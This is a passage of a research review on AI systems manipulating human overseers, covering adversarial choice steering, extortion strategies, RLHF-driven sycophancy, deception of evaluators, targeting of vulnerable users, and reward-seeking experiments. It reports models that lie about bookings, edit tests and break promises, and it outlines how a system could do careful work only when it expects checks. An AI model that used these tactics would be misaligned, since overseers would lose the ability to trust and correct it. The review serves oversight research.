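In the third task, a person played ten rounds as an investor and the adversary played as a trustee. Each round, the investor received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The researchers tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of that sum. They first collected data from 232 people whose trustee made random repayments. People generally invested more after a larger repayment, so large early repayments could increase the amount the adversary received later.

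One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible. Against 209 people, it began with high repayments, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If a person invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75% to encourage larger investments. It earned significantly more than the random trustee, but this comparison is a poor measure of how much it gained by steering. The random trustee returned half of what it received on average, so an adversary could have beaten it just by returning less.

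The other version, which played against 155 people, tried to make both players' total earnings equal. If a person invests 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third leaves each player with 20. This version also repaid a lot in early rounds to encourage investments large enough for it to even out the earnings later. The final gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random trustee or the version that maximised its own earnings. The same method can therefore steer people toward an outcome they may prefer, depending on what the designers reward.

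An agent's average gain can also come from a minority of the people it faces. In *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour*, a 2026 study of a 30-round auction, the stronger of two agents earned an average of 171 points against people, but its median result was a loss of 85. It must have lost points in at least half of its games and made up for them with large gains in others. Neither agent adapted to the person it faced.

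### The choice engineering competition

The task with two squares came from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The competition was meant to test whether mathematical models of learning steer people better than psychological intuition does. Entrants could submit a static schedule, which fixed all the rewards in advance, or a dynamic one, which responded to each person's choices. Both kinds had to assign 25 rewards to each option over 100 trials.

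Simulations had suggested that a good model would help a great deal. An obvious schedule, which puts the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end, led a Q-learning program to choose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule designed for Q-learning raised this to 64%, and a dynamic one to 70%. But schedules designed for a different model, CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), reached only 53% and 52% against the same program. CATIE combines several tendencies that psychologists have found in people's choices.

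Real people behaved more like CATIE. In results that Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein published in 2025, the most effective schedule used CATIE and did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or intuition alone, according to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*.

That ranking can hold only for the static schedules, because a dynamic program based on intuition did better than every other entry. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this program, RaCaS. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem designed it on the assumption that people like to feel they have worked out a pattern. It rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If a person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they chose the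 target again. RaCaS mostly placed the other option's rewards on trials when choosing the target was also rewarded, or left them until the end.

| Method | Responds to the person's choices? | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on a model of people | Yes | 70% |
| RaCaS | Yes | 69.8% |
| Best static schedule in the competition | No | About 65% |
| Best static schedule from the designers of RaCaS | No | About 64% |

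The figure for the best static schedule follows from the margins by which the two versions of RaCaS beat it. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers reports that their own best static schedule, also based on intuition, did not differ significantly from the winner. CATIE's advantage over the best intuitive schedule was therefore small.

The machines gained little from watching the individual. A static schedule that used no information about the person moved choices about 15 percentage points from an even split, and the dynamic methods added only about 5 more. If the same holds outside this task, a system could steer a new overseer nearly as well as one it had observed for some time. The trained adversary and RaCaS did about equally well, so designers who understood one common human tendency could exploit it without a neural network.

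Steering typically cost people only a few cents. The 262 people who faced RaCaS found an average of about 25.4 rewards, roughly what they would have found by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the options averaged 28, and the rest averaged 24.6. People who faced the other entries usually found more. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 30.6, and the rest averaged 28.6. With more at stake, people might have explored more and found the rewards that RaCaS was hiding.

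### Explaining and detecting steering

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why this kind of steering works. They modelled people's choices with a network of only four units, small enough to analyse directly. For each kind of event, such as choosing an option and getting no reward, they calculated an "attractor", the point where a person's preference would settle if the event kept repeating.

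In the two-option task, the adversary moved the attractor for unrewarded choices from −0.24 to +1.11 on the log-odds scale, so the preference settled at a 75% chance of choosing the option in question instead of 44%. In the task with rare shapes, the attractor for holding back also changed sign. George and colleagues conclude that adversaries change how people respond to events in general, rather than manipulating them one trial at a time. RaCaS may be an example, since it taught people to treat several unrewarded choices in a row as part of a pattern and not as a reason to leave.

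They also report that 36% of people resisted the steering and that a person's baseline attractor predicted her susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. Part of this correlation may result from how susceptibility is measured. The slope is −0.86 log-odds units of susceptibility per unit of baseline, which suggests that susceptibility measures how far a person moved from her starting point. If steering brought everyone to about the same place, people who started further away would have moved more, and the slope would be −1, even if everyone was equally easy to steer.

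George and colleagues propose an audit based on this work. An auditor would fit the small network to each user's record of choices and flag anyone whose attractor had moved outside the normal range. An employer could try this on overseers' approval records, but it would need to know how those records normally change. Approval can also rise without steering, as it did among Yu and colleagues' repeat reviewers, and it can rise because the system has improved. To tell these cases apart, the employer would have to check the quality of what the overseers approved.

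### Extortion and resistance

People in the two-option task did not know that anything was working against them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects in every round, so a person can see how her opponent treats her and respond in kind. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) used a version in which each player earned 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the other player earned nothing.

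William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player can control the relationship between the two players' earnings when the game repeats indefinitely. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, a strategy that depends only on the previous round is enough. An extortionate strategy in Hilbe and colleagues' game enforces

her average payoff − 10 = s × (its average payoff − 10)

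where s is a number between 0 and 1. With s = 1/3, she earns one cent above 10 for every three that the extortioner does. She earns most by always cooperating, which would bring her about 19 cents a round and the extortioner about 37. The strategy needs no model of her. It works by commitment, like an announced checking rate, and relies on her to find her own best reply.

Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a program, without telling them whether their opponent was a person. The strongly extortionate program defected in the first round and after any round in which both players defected. It cooperated 69% of the time after both had cooperated. The strongly generous program always cooperated after mutual cooperation, sometimes cooperated after the student had defected, and was not designed to earn more than the student.

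The extortionate program earned 19.2 cents a round and its opponents about 13, but it would have earned about twice as much if they had always cooperated. The generous program earned 23.7 cents a round. Across the mild and strong versions of both strategies, students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity. By not cooperating fully, the students who faced strong extortion gave up about 6 cents a round, or nearly €4 over the game. Each 10-percentage-point drop in their cooperation rate cost them 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

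Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment, and more than half of the students said that equality had affected their decisions. But a habit of copying their opponent's last move could have had the same effect. Students cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent cooperated and 22% of the time after it defected. An extortioner defects often, so students with this habit would defect often too, whether or not they meant to punish it.

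Longer games against a known computer had a different result. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested the same two strong strategies on 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether students knew they were playing a computer. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a round and mutual defection earned each 1. In 500-round games against a known computer, the extortionate program averaged 2.943 points a round and the generous one 2.263. By Press and Dyson's formula, the students would have earned about 1.65 points a round against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one.

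Students who faced the extortioner in these games cooperated 56% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner earned 3.127 points a round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. When the game lasted only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same score against students who knew they were playing a computer. Against students who did not know, the generous program earned more in both the short and the long games. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need time to learn how a strategy with random elements responds to them.

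This is the more relevant result for overseers, who know they are dealing with a machine and may answer hundreds of its requests a week. An AI system could do just enough good work that an overseer would rather keep it than reject everything, while cutting corners on the rest. If she treated its behaviour as fixed, she might learn to put up with the corner-cutting.

However, she or her employer can often replace or retrain the system, which the students could not do. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, a player in each group could replace one of the others. The 13 players with this power who turned to extortion earned 27.1 cents a round, while their partners earned 16.1. The 16 who had this power but did not turn to extortion earned 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation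 payoff*, found that extortion between people succeeded only in games where it could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation collapse. An overseer who can replace the system is in the stronger position, but only if she notices what it is doing and is willing to act.

Outside rewards can make punishment less effective. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people again gave up money to punish extortionate players, but those players did not become more cooperative. Extortion paid off for them only because they could win a €10 bonus on top of their earnings from the game. An overseer's rejections may similarly have little effect on a system if its training rewards something else more strongly.

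### Which of these powers an AI system has

An AI agent under review has some control over the order and timing of its requests, as the adversary did in the task with rare shapes. It can also first earn its overseer's trust through careful work, as the trust-game adversary did through early repayments. If it remembers the session, it can adjust to the overseer's responses.

An AI system can use a version of the burning tactic if it can predict when its overseer will check its work. An overseer who approves something without reading it does not find out what a careful reading would have shown, just as people in the two-option task never saw the reward they had missed. If the system did good work whenever she was likely to check and poor work otherwise, she would come to think that checking is a waste of time. Random checks would prevent this because the system could not predict them.

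But the system has much less control over her experience than these adversaries had. In the two-option task, the squares were identical and the adversary decided what reward each would give, so past rewards were the only guide to a good choice. An overseer can read the code, run tests or ask a colleague, and her employer may hear from users when something breaks. The 20-point shift was in choices between two equally good options, so it does not mean that a machine could get an overseer to approve 20% more bad work.

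Advice is closer to what an AI system can control. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar et al., 2026), teams of three people answered trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant, not knowing that it was working against them. The assistant chose when to mislead them by using a model of how their trust in it changed. A model based on cognitive psychology did not do much worse than the alternative, which fits RaCaS's success with a simple idea about people. Unlike an overseer reading code, though, a team that does not know the answer has little to check the advice against.

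An AI system may also lack the training that made the adversaries effective. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary for hundreds of thousands of steps against a learner model. A deployed system cannot practise on its overseer in that way, although its developer could train it on a model of many overseers. The adversary was also rewarded for results over a whole game. Training that scores each suggestion only by the response to it does not reward an AI system for making the overseer more trusting later, but training that rewards approval over a whole session does, even if nobody intends the system to steer.

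## Experiments that train AI models on human approval

A reward model inherits its raters' weaknesses, so RLHF can teach an AI model to exploit them even if nobody intends it and the AI model has no beliefs about its raters. Researchers have studied this most closely for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

### How far raters reward agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected in three datasets: Chatbot Arena, with votes from users of a public website; HH-RLHF, with ratings from crowdworkers; and Community Alignment, with ratings from annotators in five countries. A language model scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human labels about 92% of the time.

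| Ratings | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two sets and 52% in the third. This isn't necessarily a weakness, because a good answer agrees with a user who is right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters still favored agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment they leaned slightly against it, by 2.3 points. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

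Raters' preference for agreement therefore varies. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which may make them more lenient toward answers that share their mistakes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent people. The three sets also differ in their questions and instructions, so comparing them cannot show whether the conjecture is correct.

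### How training amplifies a small preference

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect after training. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of RLHF that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how hard training pushes the model toward high rewards. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another, then

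odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βΔ)

where Δ is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting.

On the scale that Christiano and colleagues used, where a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, a 59% preference corresponds to a Δ of about 0.36. If a model starts out agreeing with a false belief 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), training raises that to 60% with β = 5 and 90% with β = 10. If raters prefer agreement only 52% of the time, the rate rises to 27% with β = 5 and 36% with β = 10. The 59% preference was measured over all claims, not just false ones, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions about any real model.

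The result also depends on how often the model agrees with the false belief before training. With β = 5 and the stronger preference, training raises a 1% rate of agreement to only 6%. A model that is unsure of the facts agrees more often to begin with, so training has more to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less common on the rest.

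Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the simple example, a penalty of 0.36 would cancel the raters' preference and keep the model's rate of agreement at 20%. But developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, or the model might learn to exploit the detector instead.

### Exploiting the reward model or the people

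A high score from a reward model does not prove that a person would be fooled. Reward models make mistakes of their own, which a model in training can also exploit. For example, one early summarising program learned to score well on an automatic measure while writing summaries that people could barely read and would have rejected.

To show that a model has learned to exploit people through training, an experiment needs new human judgments of the model's outputs and a reliable record of which outputs are correct. If the reward rises but human approval does not, the model has exploited only the reward model. If approval and correctness rise together, the model has probably improved. If approval rises but correctness does not, this points to exploitation of people, especially if the false positive rate (how often people approve incorrect outputs) also rises.

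### The first test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment of this kind, using two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

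The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated earlier evaluators' judgments of such arguments and once with a reward model that learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they first watched how people checked programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

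Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each and access to the story. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
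|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluators' judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first setting, the evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. They were still trying after training, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, so the increase in approval did not come from a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues had already dropped 10 of their 45 recruits for the reading task, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model.

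The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on tests. One of its programs passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

The programming result closely fits the definition of leverage. The students' response pattern was to try a few simple inputs, and the reward favoured programs that passed such checks. If the students had missed the same share of errors at random, their false positive rate would have stayed at 29.6%, so the 18.3-point increase is an estimate of the model's leverage on wrong programs. However, the researchers built the pattern into the reward, so the experiment does not show that a model would have found it from ratings alone.

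Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgment. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the stand-in. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

### The dispute over the reading experiments

The reward in the reading experiments was more flawed than the original paper made clear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the model. They estimate that this left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable.

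The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. A model trained in this setup can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

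They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. This limit may have encouraged denser programs, which are harder for people to read.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment, giving both the model and the reward model the whole story. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. Their test for reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better) was whether the reward rose while accuracy fell, and this no longer happened.

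The December 2025 forum version of the critique includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they meant the reward to be flawed, because real evaluators with little time cannot check a long article either. They add that other developers also shorten inputs during training. They also say they never instructed the model to deceive the people in the study or rewarded it for doing so. They therefore still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

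This defence is only partly convincing. The reward model had no access to the story, so it could not check even the one or more quotations that a person with the story could look up in three minutes. The earlier evaluators whose judgments it imitated also had help, including a tool that verified quotations. The reading experiments therefore trained the model against a grader that had much less information than the people it stood for, which makes them poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

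The critique is limited because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They attribute the original reward hacking to the missing text, but the hacking also disappeared when they kept the new model and instructions and removed most of the text again, so something else they changed must have mattered as well. Accuracy stayed close to chance in that run, so the model could still have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and only new human verdicts could rule that out.

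Evaluators could also accept fewer wrong answers from a more accurate model, even if each one is harder to catch. In the corrected experiment, the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. If the false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, evaluators would accept wrong answers in about 20% of all cases, down from 24%.

The critique does not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from these models after training, even though they could consult the stories or run the programs. So training against a poor grader can produce work that fools better-informed people. The programming result is stronger because the tests gave the model a real, if incomplete, measure of correctness. Chandna and colleagues wrote in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of that effect.

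They also do not dispute the general risk. They note that models in commercial use have learned to mislead people, but after training on users' reactions rather than paid raters' judgments. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Training on users' reactions

Researchers at Meta ran a much larger test with real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in the reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users randomly assigned to it.

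Compared with the version that put no weight on hearts, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a small weight and 28% more to the version with a larger weight. People had given hearts to about one message in a thousand, so the larger increase amounts to roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Both versions trained for hearts scored lower on automatic measures of helpfulness and safety.

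Han and colleagues had noticed that people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. When the training put too much weight on hearts, the model began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It had learned when people react as well as what they like. The live test shows that training on predicted reactions can change real people's reactions, but it did not measure whether users accepted more wrong answers.

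Users usually react to advice before they know how it turned out, which adds to the problem. *RLHS* (2025) compared ordinary RLHF, which uses immediate feedback, with a method that uses simulated outcomes to give feedback in hindsight. The model trained on immediate feedback earned higher satisfaction at first, but it had lower ratings in hindsight and was less useful. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF likewise raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also made empty rhetoric and unverified claims more common in a test about shopping advice.

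### Models that single out susceptible users

A model can learn to treat users differently if their messages reveal enough about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small Meta model, which already had ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that simulated users.

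| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to someone tempted by a harmful act | Supporting the desire | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Booking travel with a tool that fails | Hiding the failure | To report a successful booking or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advising someone unsure about a harmful act | A good experience after the act | To leave out the risks |
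| Answering political questions | Sharing the user's view | To agree with even extreme views |

In the first setting, Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details, encouraged only them, and gave the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, because the tests contained none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

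Such a small group is enough because a model that can identify its members can give harmful advice only to them and lose no points with other users. Suppose harmful advice gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one with anyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving it to everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per user. But if 90% of susceptible users and 1% of the others mention a certain detail about themselves, about 65% of the people who mention it are susceptible, so giving them harmful advice gains points on average. If 5% of the others mention it, only about 27% of the people who mention it are susceptible, and the advice loses points on average.

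The experiment does not show which of these cases is closer to real life. Williams and colleagues chose the share of susceptible users, instructed the simulator how they would respond, and gave them backgrounds that suggested dependence or gullibility. They report that targeting also occurred without any mention of gullibility, but the two groups still had to differ in some way that the model could see. Simulated feedback can show that an ordinary training method will lead a model to find and use such a difference when one exists, but not how many real people would reward harmful advice or how easily a model could recognize them.

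Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to discourage users from travelling, a harm that was harder for the filtering model to detect. Adding standard safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to protect the users whom the model had learned to target.

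Williams and colleagues acknowledge that paid raters are harder to single out than users. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. Raters who talk to the model before rating it are an exception, because their messages may contain the same kinds of cues as users' messages.

### When a model's own answers shape the ratings

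Raters can also strengthen a model's unwanted habit without making any mistakes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that raters usually compare answers written by the model in training and record only which one they prefer. If the better answers happen to share some other feature, the ratings will seem to favour that feature too.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built a model in which this happened. When a request contained the phrase "can you", the model wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. They had another language model, GPT-4.1, rank four answers to each of 5,120 requests, and paired the best answer with the worst. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When people ranked the answers instead, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

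When GPT-4.1 compared answers that were otherwise similar, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the version with "AI" a higher score 76.9% of the time. Two standard training methods then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. Generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one also amplified features that matter more, including sexist claims, promotion of particular brands and an interest in self-preservation.

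More careful raters would not solve this problem, because the raters were already choosing the better answers. Even independent reward models that penalized the word selected more answers containing it, because those answers were still the best available. The effect disappeared when Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the word equally good. It returned when they added a weak link between the word and quality, and the share of answers with the word rose from 11.0% to 33.2% when a reward model picked the best of 16.

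Training on the skewed ratings also affected models that had no such link. One model's use of the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4%, and another's from 11.0% to 15.0%. In a separate test, Hahm and colleagues mixed skewed comparisons into ordinary ratings, and the word became more common once the skewed comparisons made up 5% of the total.

Collecting new ratings of the trained model's answers and starting again reduced the effect by the fifth round. By then nearly all of the answers contained the word, so the new comparisons no longer connected it with quality. But the answers also improved more slowly in that round.

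Hahm and colleagues had to create the links they studied, so it is unclear whether such links often arise in ordinary training. But they cite earlier work in which reward models trained to prefer truthful statements also showed a political bias.

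## Tests of whether models act on beliefs about their graders

A model can learn to exploit its raters without knowing anything about them. A model with usable information about its grader could also exploit a weakness that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, and could change its behaviour as soon as it learned that the grader had changed. Researchers call this information the model's beliefs about its grader, and have tested both whether models have such beliefs and whether they act on them.

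To test whether a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes. Observing the model is not enough while the grader rewards what the developers want. If the developers want honest reports and the grader gives them high scores, a model that follows the developers' wishes and a model that only pursues a high score will both report honestly. The two would behave differently only if they came to believe that the grader rewarded something else.

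The easiest way to give a model a new belief about its grader is to put the information in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a more capable model may not believe such a prompt, or may recognise it as a test and give the answer it expects the testers to prefer.

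### Planting opposite beliefs

The full study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), planted beliefs in models by training them on invented documents. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 texts, such as blog posts, memos and news articles, set in a world where the belief was true. The texts described what a grader rewarded but never showed an AI model acting on it, so that the trained model would have no behaviour to copy.

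Most of the beliefs concerned trivial coding style. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a single expression (a comprehension) or step by step in a loop. Both are equally correct, so little would lead a model to choose one over the other except habit or somebody's wishes.

Planting one preference at a time did not work. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law and began to use comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal was to serve users might adopt the grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it.

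Højmark and colleagues therefore gave each model two opposed preferences. One copy learned that the grader rewarded comprehensions while users preferred loops, and another copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = comprehension rate when the grader prefers them − comprehension rate when users prefer them

A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 points, and one that always followed users would have a gap of −100. A gap near zero could mean that neither preference influences the model, or that the model did not recall the documents while it was programming.

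To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning toward the grader, though it did move the model toward users. Even so, the method is better supported as a measure of how closely models follow graders than of how closely they follow people.

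### What changed while o3 was training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints, versions of o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning to improve its abilities. None had been through safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three matters of style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was set against users, leadership or the law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to everyone's preferences. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some of the others.

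A second experiment, with more at stake than coding style, tested whether the model would break a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The planted documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

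| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the two preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It then worked out that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, called its plan "explicit deception" and used the tool anyway. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late one.

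The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed little, but learning that it rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise nine times out of ten. One would expect this if the model had already assumed it would be graded on finishing the task. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they all discussed honesty at length.

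### Models that had learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 2 points before the training and 15 after. The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models that learned to do this seem to have also become more willing to do whatever a grader rewards.

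The main caveat is that the evidence of an increase during training comes from one run of one family of models. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and the researchers had to revise their documents and training methods many times before the beliefs reliably affected behaviour. The documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Some may have made the grader more convincing than its rivals, although that could not explain the increase between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. The released version of o3 had further training, including safety training, so the 87% figure does not describe the model the public used.

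### Errors a model has only read about

The coding experiments show that models respond to what a grader prefers. An earlier Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), tested whether a model would exploit a grader's mistakes. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 invented errors in reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models gave recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even when it did not belong, and penalised answers that recommended seeing a doctor.

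The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then with a simulated reward model that actually made those errors. The simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting the other 5, and the researchers removed any examples in which the model being trained could have exploited them. The trained model exploited those 5 as well. Two more runs, each with a different set of 5 held back, had similar results.

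The model also acted on reward-model errors that it learned about only from the prompt. Marks and colleagues gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models liked unnecessary blocks of code, and asked it about a different article. The model was more likely to adopt a preference attributed to reward models than one attributed to others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, so it had not simply become more suggestible.

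Knowing about the errors was not enough to make the model exploit them; it also had to be rewarded for doing so. After reading the documents but before the rest of its training, it exploited the errors about as often as the original Haiku did. The documents also mattered, since models that went through the later training without them showed much less of the general behaviour.

The training method may matter too. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. When they trained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out errors. When they trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers, the behaviour did not carry over to those errors.

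Marks and colleagues had also trained their model to hide what it was doing, and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could search its training data found the cause of its behavior. The fourth, which like most overseers could only talk to the model, spent more than 70 working hours without finding it.

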